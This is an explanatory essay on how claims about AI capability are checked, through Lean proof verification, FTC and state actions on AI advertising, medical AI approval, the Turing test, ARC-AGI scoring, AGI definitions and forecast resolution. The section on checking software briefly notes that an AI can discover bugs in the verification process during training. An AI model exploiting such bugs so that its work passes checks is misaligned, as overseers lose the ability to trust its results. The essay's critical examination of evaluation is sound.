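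The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take mathematicians years to read. The Lean community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed the result, its extension to a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, and a 76,000-line version of the proof that had appeared on November 25.

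This speed is possible because Lean divides the work. A small core program checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the basic rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, whoever wrote it.

People then have to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The statement consists of a few lines and some standard definitions, and Lean's shared library already contained a formal version for comparison. Checkers also have to make sure that the proof has no hidden assumptions. An author can make Lean temporarily accept an unfinished step or can add a new assumption, but Lean can list everything a proof relies on.

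Olympiad problems can be hard to state formally. The first problem in 2025 asked for every number *k* for which a certain arrangement of lines exists. A program could answer "every *k* for which the arrangement exists", which is true and easy to prove but worthless, so a person has to decide what counts as an answer. Buzzard also noted that AI teams could choose how to formalize a question and might try several versions until the machine made progress on one. Before the 2025 IMO, he had suggested that the organizers publish an official Lean translation, but they didn't reply.

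The checking software may also contain errors. Myers warned in Jiang's thread that it is harder than one might hope to verify that a Lean file contains a valid proof of the right statement, and that an AI can discover bugs in the verification process during training. That was a good reason to run several independent checks on the Riemann proof.

These checks settled whether the hypothesis is true, but not whether the proof was new, because Lean would have accepted the old solutions to the Erdős problems just as readily. This hardly mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, since an earlier solution to the most famous open problem in mathematics could not have gone unnoticed. For an obscure problem, someone still has to search the literature and ask specialists.

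A Lean check also doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. The finished file would look the same whether Alpöge had supplied every important idea or none. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The claim that a mathematician and an AI together did what no one had managed in 167 years is as secure as a mathematical claim can be. But to judge a claim about Claude alone, outsiders would need records of the work, such as the full exchange between the two.

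A successful proof also doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions, with Lean versions, to ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. The ten proofs are valid either way, but the model's success rate would be 83% if it had attempted 12 problems and 1% if it had attempted 1,000.

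## When regulators and courts test a claim

Kevin Weil could withdraw the claim about the Erdős problems by deleting a post, but a company that makes an unsupported claim in an advertisement may have to pay money and write to its customers. Companies cannot sell some medical products until a regulator has accepted their evidence.

Regulators often ask whether a company had good evidence when it made a claim, and they may not need to determine, as a scientist would, whether the claim is true.

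### Who has to prove what

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, must prove three things to show that an advertisement is deceptive. The advertisement must convey the claim to reasonable consumers, the claim must be false or unsubstantiated, and the claim must be likely to affect what people buy or do (FTC, *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation*, 2002). A claim is false if the evidence contradicts it, and unsubstantiated if the advertiser had no "reasonable basis" for it.

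The FTC's policy on unsubstantiated claims (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. How much evidence they need depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have such tests.

Suppose a company advertises that its app identifies mushrooms as well as an expert, but has never tested the app. Two years later, a university finds that the app does match experts. Scientists would uphold the claim, but the company still broke the law when it published the advertisement. The FTC can consider the later evidence, so it might decide not to sue or ask for a narrower order.

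In a private false advertising lawsuit, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is false or deceptive, according to *Substantiation in the Courts*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. The consequences of a lack of evidence therefore depend on who brings the case.

| Type of case | Who has to show what | Result if nobody has good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FTC charge that a claim is false | The FTC must show that it is untrue | The charge fails |
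| FTC charge that a claim is unsubstantiated | The FTC must show that the advertiser's evidence was inadequate | The advertiser loses |
| Private false-advertising suit | The person suing must show that the claim is false or deceptive | The suit fails |
| Approval before sale | The company must show that the product works | The product stays off the market |

Demanding more evidence stops some false claims but also suppresses some true ones, because testing costs money. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012), written by three former senior FTC officials, defends the FTC's practice of weighing the risk of allowing false claims against the risk of suppressing true ones. It contrasts this practice with the less flexible standard of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices.

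### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". For $36 every two months, subscribers could generate demand letters, contracts and filings for small claims court. The company's website displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that compared the service favorably with human lawyers. A high-school student had written the quoted words for a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

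The FTC's *Complaint* treated DoNotPay's advertisements as a claim that the service "operates like a human lawyer", for example by applying the relevant law to each subscriber's situation. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested this. It also alleged that employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the output of most of the legal features, and that the company had not hired any lawyers to do so.

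According to the FTC, when a subscriber wanted to sue over an assault, DoNotPay's chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident and then for any questions or concerns. It gave the same irrelevant reply about personal details whatever the subscriber wrote, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which the FTC said the service could not do.

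The FTC charged that DoNotPay's comparison with a human lawyer was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so the agency could rely on the company's lack of testing and did not have to measure how DoNotPay's letters compared with a lawyer's. The complaint has no comparison group or human baseline, both of which a scientific test would need.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025 (FTC, 2025). The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

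Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, DoNotPay may claim that its service performs like a lawyer, or like any other professional, only if it has "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have produced and assessed this evidence objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. For five years after it last makes such a claim, the company must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on the claim. Graders of the olympiad results never saw the failed attempts. The order addresses that problem by requiring the company to keep unfavorable records, but only the FTC has a right to inspect them.

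DoNotPay settled, so no court weighed the evidence. The FTC's account leaves little doubt that the service fell far short of a lawyer, but the case formally established only that DoNotPay had to stop making the claim until it could support it.

Enforcement was also slow. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, the company's chief executive promised to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the FTC still found it in the company's app store listings in November 2023.

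### Accuracy claims by Pieces and Workado

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement the AI presents as fact. This claim is about accuracy rather than matching doctors, but hospitals would need to know the error rate before trusting the software with work their staff would otherwise do.

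In a press release after an investigation, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the company's figures "likely inaccurate." The release does not give a corrected rate or explain how investigators reached this conclusion.

Such a low error rate is hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, the highest true rate *r* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough material, but someone would have had to compare a large sample with the patients' records.

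The settlement, announced in September 2024, included no fine, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). For five years, Pieces must either disclose what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The definition of a "severe" error matters because a company can lower its rate of such errors by counting fewer errors as severe.

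Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Neither side had to prove its case, so the settlement did not establish the software's true error rate.

The FTC brought a case against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) reports that the model behind the tool correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text, little better than a coin toss. The model's developers had trained or adjusted it for academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. Like many human-level claims, the 98% figure failed because it did not apply to the task customers had in mind.

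The FTC's order requires Workado to have evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring cautioned that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing, and expected the standard to include information about a model's training and testing.

The Trump administration has since told the FTC to drop AI cases that unduly burden innovation. In December 2025, the agency canceled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. But *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) shows that the agency still pursues companies that misdescribe their own products. Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, agreed to a settlement with an $18 million judgment over unsupported claims about earnings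 and performance. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, was one of the five commissioners who approved the DoNotPay order.

### Babylon's exam score

In June 2018, the British company Babylon Health announced that its medical chatbot had scored 81% on questions from the qualifying exam for family doctors. Babylon was already working with the National Health Service, so the claim mattered to patients as well as investors.

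The company compared the 81% with a figure of 72%, which reporters described in two ways. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, called it the average mark for real doctors. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities 'on par with human doctors'* (2018) called it the average pass mark. A pass mark is the lowest score that qualifies, and most people who pass score higher. If 72% was the pass mark, the chatbot had passed but had not necessarily beaten the average candidate.

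The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, objected that Babylon had tested the chatbot on the college's revision questions, which did not necessarily cover the same range or meet the same standard as the real exam. Martin Marshall, the college's vice chair, called it "dubious" to say that the chatbot had outperformed the average candidate.

Babylon had also written 100 questions of its own. The chatbot scored 80% on them, while seven doctors scored between 64% and 94%, according to MobiHealthNews. With only seven doctors, one low score has a large effect on the average. If the doctor who scored 64% had scored 80%, their average would have risen by more than two points.

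Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong made this criticism in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in *The Lancet* in November 2018. They noted that Babylon's study had not tested whether its differences were statistically significant, and that doctors had entered the symptoms, although the product was for patients. Bean's trial at Oxford later showed how much it can matter who uses the system, since members of the public using chatbots got far worse results than the chatbots did alone on the same cases. Fraser and colleagues found no convincing evidence that Babylon's system was better than doctors in realistic use, though they did not show that it was worse.

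No regulator or court appears to have ruled on Babylon's exam claim. The college could dispute it publicly but had no power to make the company withdraw it. Babylon listed in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion. It ran out of money and collapsed in 2023, and another health company, eMed, bought its British business. The collapse does not show whether Babylon's chatbot could match a doctor.

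### Approval before sale: IDx-DR

Regulators and courts usually apply advertising law after customers have bought a product. Companies that make medical devices must often convince a regulator before they can sell them. In April 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, as Google's system does. It was the first device the FDA authorized to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

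Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues described the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care clinics in the United States. Clinic staff without experience in eye photography took the images after a short training course, so the trial also tested whether the system worked when its intended users operated it.

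A separate reading center in Wisconsin set the correct answers. Its graders had photographs that covered more of the retina than those given to the AI, along with scans of the retina's layers, which Google's specialists had lacked. Their answers still depended partly on judgment.

The trial tested whether IDx-DR could detect disease that was worse than mild. The researchers set goals for sensitivity and specificity before it began, so they could not choose an easier target after seeing the results.

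| | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

These figures cover the 819 people who got a result from both the AI and the reading center, and they are adjusted because the researchers recruited extra patients at high risk. Before that adjustment, the system caught 173 of the 198 people with the disease and raised false alarms for 65 of the other 621. The evidence on specificity is stronger, because its whole confidence interval lies above the goal. The interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% goal, so the true figure could be slightly under it.

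No doctors took the test, so the FDA's decision does not show that IDx-DR matches a doctor. The 85% goal reflects a judgment about how many missed cases are acceptable in a screening program. Some eye specialists might do better on the same patients and others worse. A company that wanted to advertise its system as better than an ophthalmologist would need a separate study comparing the two.

That comparison may not be the most important one for a clinic, however, because many people with diabetes do not get regular eye exams. A system that catches most cases during an ordinary appointment can help them even if a specialist would catch more. The authorization also covers only one task. IDx-DR does not look for other eye diseases, which a doctor might notice during the same exam.

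### Utah's staged approval

Utah has tried a different approach, in which an AI starts treating patients under close supervision and gains independence as it handles more cases. In January 2026, the state approved a 12-month pilot with the health company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. The AI can renew prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

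Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Even if accurate, the figure does not measure how serious the disagreements in the other 1% of cases were. Choosing a different but equally good drug and missing a dangerous interaction would each count as one disagreement.

The state relied on physician review as well as that figure. A physician has to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can act by itself in that class. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore.

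Supervision can also loosen in more steps. Suppose a state let an AI issue new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of creams, and physicians supervised it as follows:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterward |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Each stage is large enough to show that an AI often makes mistakes, but too small to rule out rare, dangerous ones. By the same formula as for Pieces, if physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be about 0.6%. In Doctronic's pilot, after 250 renewals without a mistake in a class of drugs, the rate for that class could still be 1.2%.

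Physicians can still find mistakes by checking a sample of renewals, but it takes longer. Suppose Doctronic's AI makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals. After 10,000 renewals, physicians would have checked about 1,000, with a 63% chance that at least one of those contained a serious mistake. They would also have to recognize the mistake, which may be harder when the AI has already proposed an answer.

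Physicians' approval is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. When METR asked software maintainers to review human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers rejected about a third. Physicians might also question many of one another's prescriptions. To test whether a prescribing AI matches a doctor, a state could mix the AI's prescriptions with human doctors' and have reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote each one.

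A single trial before release lets researchers check every participant against the same reference standard, including those the AI classifies as healthy. This is how Abràmoff's team knew that IDx-DR had missed 25 people. But a trial covers one version of a product under one set of conditions, and software can change after release. Staged review can catch problems that appear only in everyday use or after an update, and it limits how many patients an early failure can harm.

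Staged approval suits acne creams because most mistakes are minor and patients can see whether their skin improves. It would be a poor substitute for the IDx-DR trial, because people with diabetic retinopathy often notice nothing until it has damaged their sight. If the AI wrongly cleared them, a physician looking at the same photographs might miss the disease too. For a product like IDx-DR, a regulator can first require a trial with a strong reference standard, then use staged review to check that the results hold in ordinary clinics.

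## Raising the standard after it is met

The researchers who tested IDx-DR set the goals it had to meet before the trial began, so nobody could raise them after seeing the results. People have not agreed on a standard for claims about intelligence in general. When AI passes a famous test, some people conclude that it is intelligent, while others conclude that the test was poor. Supporters of AI then accuse the doubters of raising the standard after it was met.

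### The goalposts argument

The accusation usually takes this form:

1. Critics named a task as the mark of intelligence.
2. AI did the task.
3. The critics now deny that doing it shows intelligence.
4. So their denial is unprincipled.

Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI first published in 1979, that whenever someone got a computer to do something that seemed to need intelligence, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that this was not really thinking. People now call this the AI effect. The term describes a shift in opinion, which may be reasonable in a particular case.

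The critics who dismiss a test after AI passes it may not be the people who proposed it. If one philosopher proposed chess as the test in 1960 and another dismissed it in 1997, neither of them changed their mind.

Critics may also have offered the task as evidence of intelligence, not proof. They can then consistently remain doubtful after a machine passes, but if they would have counted a failure against it, they have to become less doubtful. Suppose a critic sees a 1% chance that a machine is generally intelligent, and thinks an intelligent machine is ten times as likely to pass a certain test as an unintelligent one. If the machine passes, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of about 9%.

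Finally, the machine may have succeeded without the ability the task was supposed to require. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of positions, and it could do nothing except play chess. People who had expected a chess champion to need general intelligence learned that it didn't, which was a good reason to stop using chess as the test.

But a critic can say after any success that the machine did it the wrong way. Three questions help to separate a fair revision from an evasion:

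- Did anyone state the new requirement before the AI met the old one?
- Do recognized human experts meet it?
- Does it predict how well the AI performs in use?

A revised standard can fail one of the three tests and still be fair. Läubli's team had judges read whole documents only after Microsoft had claimed parity in translation, but professional translators met that standard and readers do read whole articles. A requirement is probably an evasion if it was added after the claim, human professionals don't meet it, and it doesn't reflect how the work is used.

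### The Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed replacing it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing wanted a conversation that could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

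In 2014, the organizers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, above the 30% pass mark that the organizers had taken from Turing's prediction. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the Loebner Prize, an annual contest with expert judges, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize for a robust pass.

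*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) set a higher bar. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Interrogators who could not tell the difference would choose the AI about half the time. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online participants and analyzed 1,023 games.

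| AI system | Chosen as human by students | By online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The chatbot Eugene Goostman passed only a version of the Turing test that required fooling 30% of judges. ELIZA, which follows simple rules, nearly reached that mark with the online participants in Jones and Bergen's study. In the same study, GPT-4.5 passed the version most researchers regard as standard, and interrogators judged it to be the human significantly more often than the real people it competed with. Jones and Bergen did not try longer conversations or expert interrogators, which stricter versions require, including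 one written for a bet.

GPT-4.5 needed its persona to pass. Its instructions were to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. Like Goostman's, this persona lowered expectations. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone could not have been enough, because the AI had to seem more human than an actual person. They also consider how easily a model adopts a persona to be part of its ability.

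Both points are fair, but they do not show that the test measures intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a participant did not know something an AI would know. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o is far more capable. Jones and Bergen themselves call the test a measure of "humanlikeness".

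Someone who denies that GPT-4.5's success proves intelligence therefore has a good reason. Many critics had also objected in advance. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block were disputing the link between conversation and intelligence by the early 1980s. But people who had expected machines to fail the test were wrong about what machines could do. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* accepts that language models have by many measures passed the test, but concludes that Turing was wrong to treat language without a body as sufficient.

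### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The makers of the ARC-AGI tests have replaced their own standard twice. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is unique, so that test takers can't succeed by memorization. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series and, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), aims for tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low AI score at launch is therefore partly by design.

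| Version | Human score ARC Prize reports | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | 98% | 20% (2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| 2 (March 2025) | 100% | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| 3 (March 2026) | 100% | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The Claude Opus 5 scores are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

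The first version of ARC-AGI was beaten in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle. The replacement came three months later, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on it had started in late 2021, three years before o3's scores. There was already reason to replace the first version. Entries in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by having a computer try huge numbers of possible rules. Contests had also reused the same 100 hidden puzzles for years, and about 10,000 published scores had given away hints about them.

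The ARC Prize Foundation gives a different reason for moving on from the second version. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that AI companies had trained their models, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that the tests no longer measured adaptation to something new. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number code for colors, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material, but it does not show how much this training raised its score.

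The third version consists of 135 short games without instructions. Players have to discover how each game works and what counts as winning.

#### What "100% human" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." ARC Prize found that at least two people finished each game, which does not show that an ordinary person can finish all of them.

The human score has meant something different in each version. For the first, the two people who had tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but they were not chosen to represent the public. In a separate study, online workers averaged 64% on a public set of the puzzles.

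For the second version, ARC Prize tested more than 400 members of the public and kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved all or part of it. The 100% human score therefore describes a group whose members each solved different puzzles. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimated that the average tester would score 53% or less on the set used to rank AI. That estimate assumes nine or ten people tried each puzzle, but Chollet and colleagues give a range of two to ten, so the true average could be higher. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 roughly matched the average tester when it scored 52.9%, while the leaderboard still showed people 47 points ahead.

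ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts at each of the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. People finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The third version also scores efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, with a cap for very fast solutions. At launch, *h* was the second-best player's move count. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median among players who completed the level, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable target. If five people finish a level in 10, 14, 20, 26 and 40 moves, an AI that takes 20 moves scores 49% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

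This revision made the test easier for AI, though it raised scores by only about half a point at the time. The baseline still leaves out every tester who got stuck, so an AI that scores 100% has done much better than a typical tester, and one that scores 60% may have too.

#### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize originally tested every model through the same simple interface, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that this setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and cut off the older parts of long games. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup made comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

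ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its private reasoning, and the software summarizes long games instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In an adapted run, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

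The adapted setup is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember why they had made their last move. It uses features that any developer can switch on and gives no advice about the games. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, as long as both scores come from it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups.

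OpenAI cited the 99.9% score when it declared the start of an AGI era. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not accept that Astra was AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not invent this objection after the result. Yet when AI was far behind, ARC Prize had written, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Closing that gap has to count as some evidence for AGI if the gap itself was evidence against it.

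A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 may not be strong evidence of a similar gain in other abilities. Astra's standard score on the benchmark was eight times Sol's, but TNW reports that the two models tied on a broad index of abilities compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that repeatedly improves itself. These tests would be useful, but no person can redesign their own brain, so an AI should not have to do the equivalent to count as human-level.

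### The 2026 dispute over AGI

In early 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argued that AI already had human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence as strong performance (depth) in many areas (breadth). They do not require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike mind, because no person is perfect and minds could work in other ways.

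They describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, as in the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they call superhuman because few people achieve it. They conclude that language models have reached the first two, and that critics demand things of machines that they would not demand of a person, such as perfect reliability.

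This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single false statement as proof that a model is not intelligent. Their answer to the objection that AI has no body is less complete. They cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. His example shows that intelligence does not require movement, but he could still see and hear.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen's group of lowering the standard for AGI. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable ability in unfamiliar situations, and cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They consider benchmarks a poor measure of this ability because companies train models to do well on them. They also warn that the same behavior can come from different abilities. For example, pigeons can learn to sort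 new photographs by whether they contain people, but this does not mean pigeons can reason abstractly.

Their requirement is older than the results, and it matters in practice because software that fails when conditions change is less useful at work. However, they don't state what level of reliability would be enough, preferably the level measured in people, so a critic can always ask for more. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They argued that AI's solutions to Erdős problems mainly showed fast searching and recombining of existing techniques. That argument is much harder to maintain about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge, which the Lean community certified that November, although Alpöge guided the work.

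In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that people know how language models work. Engineers build them to predict text, so assuming intelligence is unnecessary to explain their behavior. On this view, establishing AGI would take evidence that the known mechanism cannot fully explain what the system does. This requirement does badly on all three questions. It came after the results, and it does not predict how well a system will work. People meet it only because neuroscience is incomplete, and they would not stop being intelligent if scientists explained the brain.

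Part of the disagreement is about words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes Chen's group for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An average person has general intelligence but could not do most skilled jobs, which is what many people expect of AGI. A model could therefore have general intelligence without being what those people mean by AGI.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, had offered a more exact standard in October 2025. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth 10%, and defines AGI as a score of 100%. The areas include knowledge, reasoning, vision, hearing and storing long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

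This requirement predates the *Nature* comment. Most educated adults would largely meet it, and a worker who forgot each day's events would struggle in many jobs. But it is too strict as a definition of intelligence. A person whose brain injury prevents new long-term memories could score at most 90%, and few people would deny that this person has general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also notes that the requirement does not specify whether an AI may wait for instructions or must act on its own. The published scores are for models more than a year old, so they do not show whether today's models qualify.

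In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test closer to what employers care about. A judge secretly designs several days of work for an AI or a skilled professional to do on a computer with internet access. For example, the judge might train the test-taker as a call-center operator, have them take calls and give them feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. The comparison with a professional keeps the standard within human reach, and the secrecy makes it hard to train for the test. But Ng does not specify how many jobs an AI must do or how many judges it must satisfy. Unless the organizers settle that beforehand, a company could announce AGI after one success even if critics want the AI tested on another job.

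## How disputed verdicts change forecasting records

People who forecast AI progress also need to settle the standard beforehand, because someone has to decide afterward whether the predicted event happened. That decision goes into each forecaster's record as a yes or a no. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores on the 2025 olympiad problems, some forecasting questions resolved as yes, while others resolved as no or stayed open.

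### How a question gets its answer

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecasting question ends as yes or no. They usually set a deadline and name a source of evidence, such as a newspaper or an official body. A resolver, who may be one person or a large group, then applies them.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the person who wrote the question normally resolves it. Kalshi, an American exchange that takes real money, has its staff decide. Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, relies on a vote by people who own a token called UMA. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter tries to vote with the majority, which is usually but not always right.

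Even a simple question can be settled with an inaccurate figure. Kalshi once asked how many people had watched the Oscars and promised to use the figure in a major news source. *The New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher number the next day. Kalshi kept the first number, so traders who had correctly predicted the audience lost.

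The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 if it is no. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so the ruling on a disputed question can make the 70% forecast look much better or much worse than a coin toss. Reversing that ruling changes the average score over 20 questions by 0.02.

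### One result, several answers

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covered several school contests, and its creator resolved the mathematics part as yes. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved as no on July 29 because its rules required that outsiders be able to run the model.

A trader objected to the second ruling. Researchers had reported that the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach gold level with the right prompts. The creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and that people who already know the solutions can steer a model toward them. The creator offered to pay the yes bettors twice their lost winnings if the same models, given the same prompts, also reached gold or came close in 2026.

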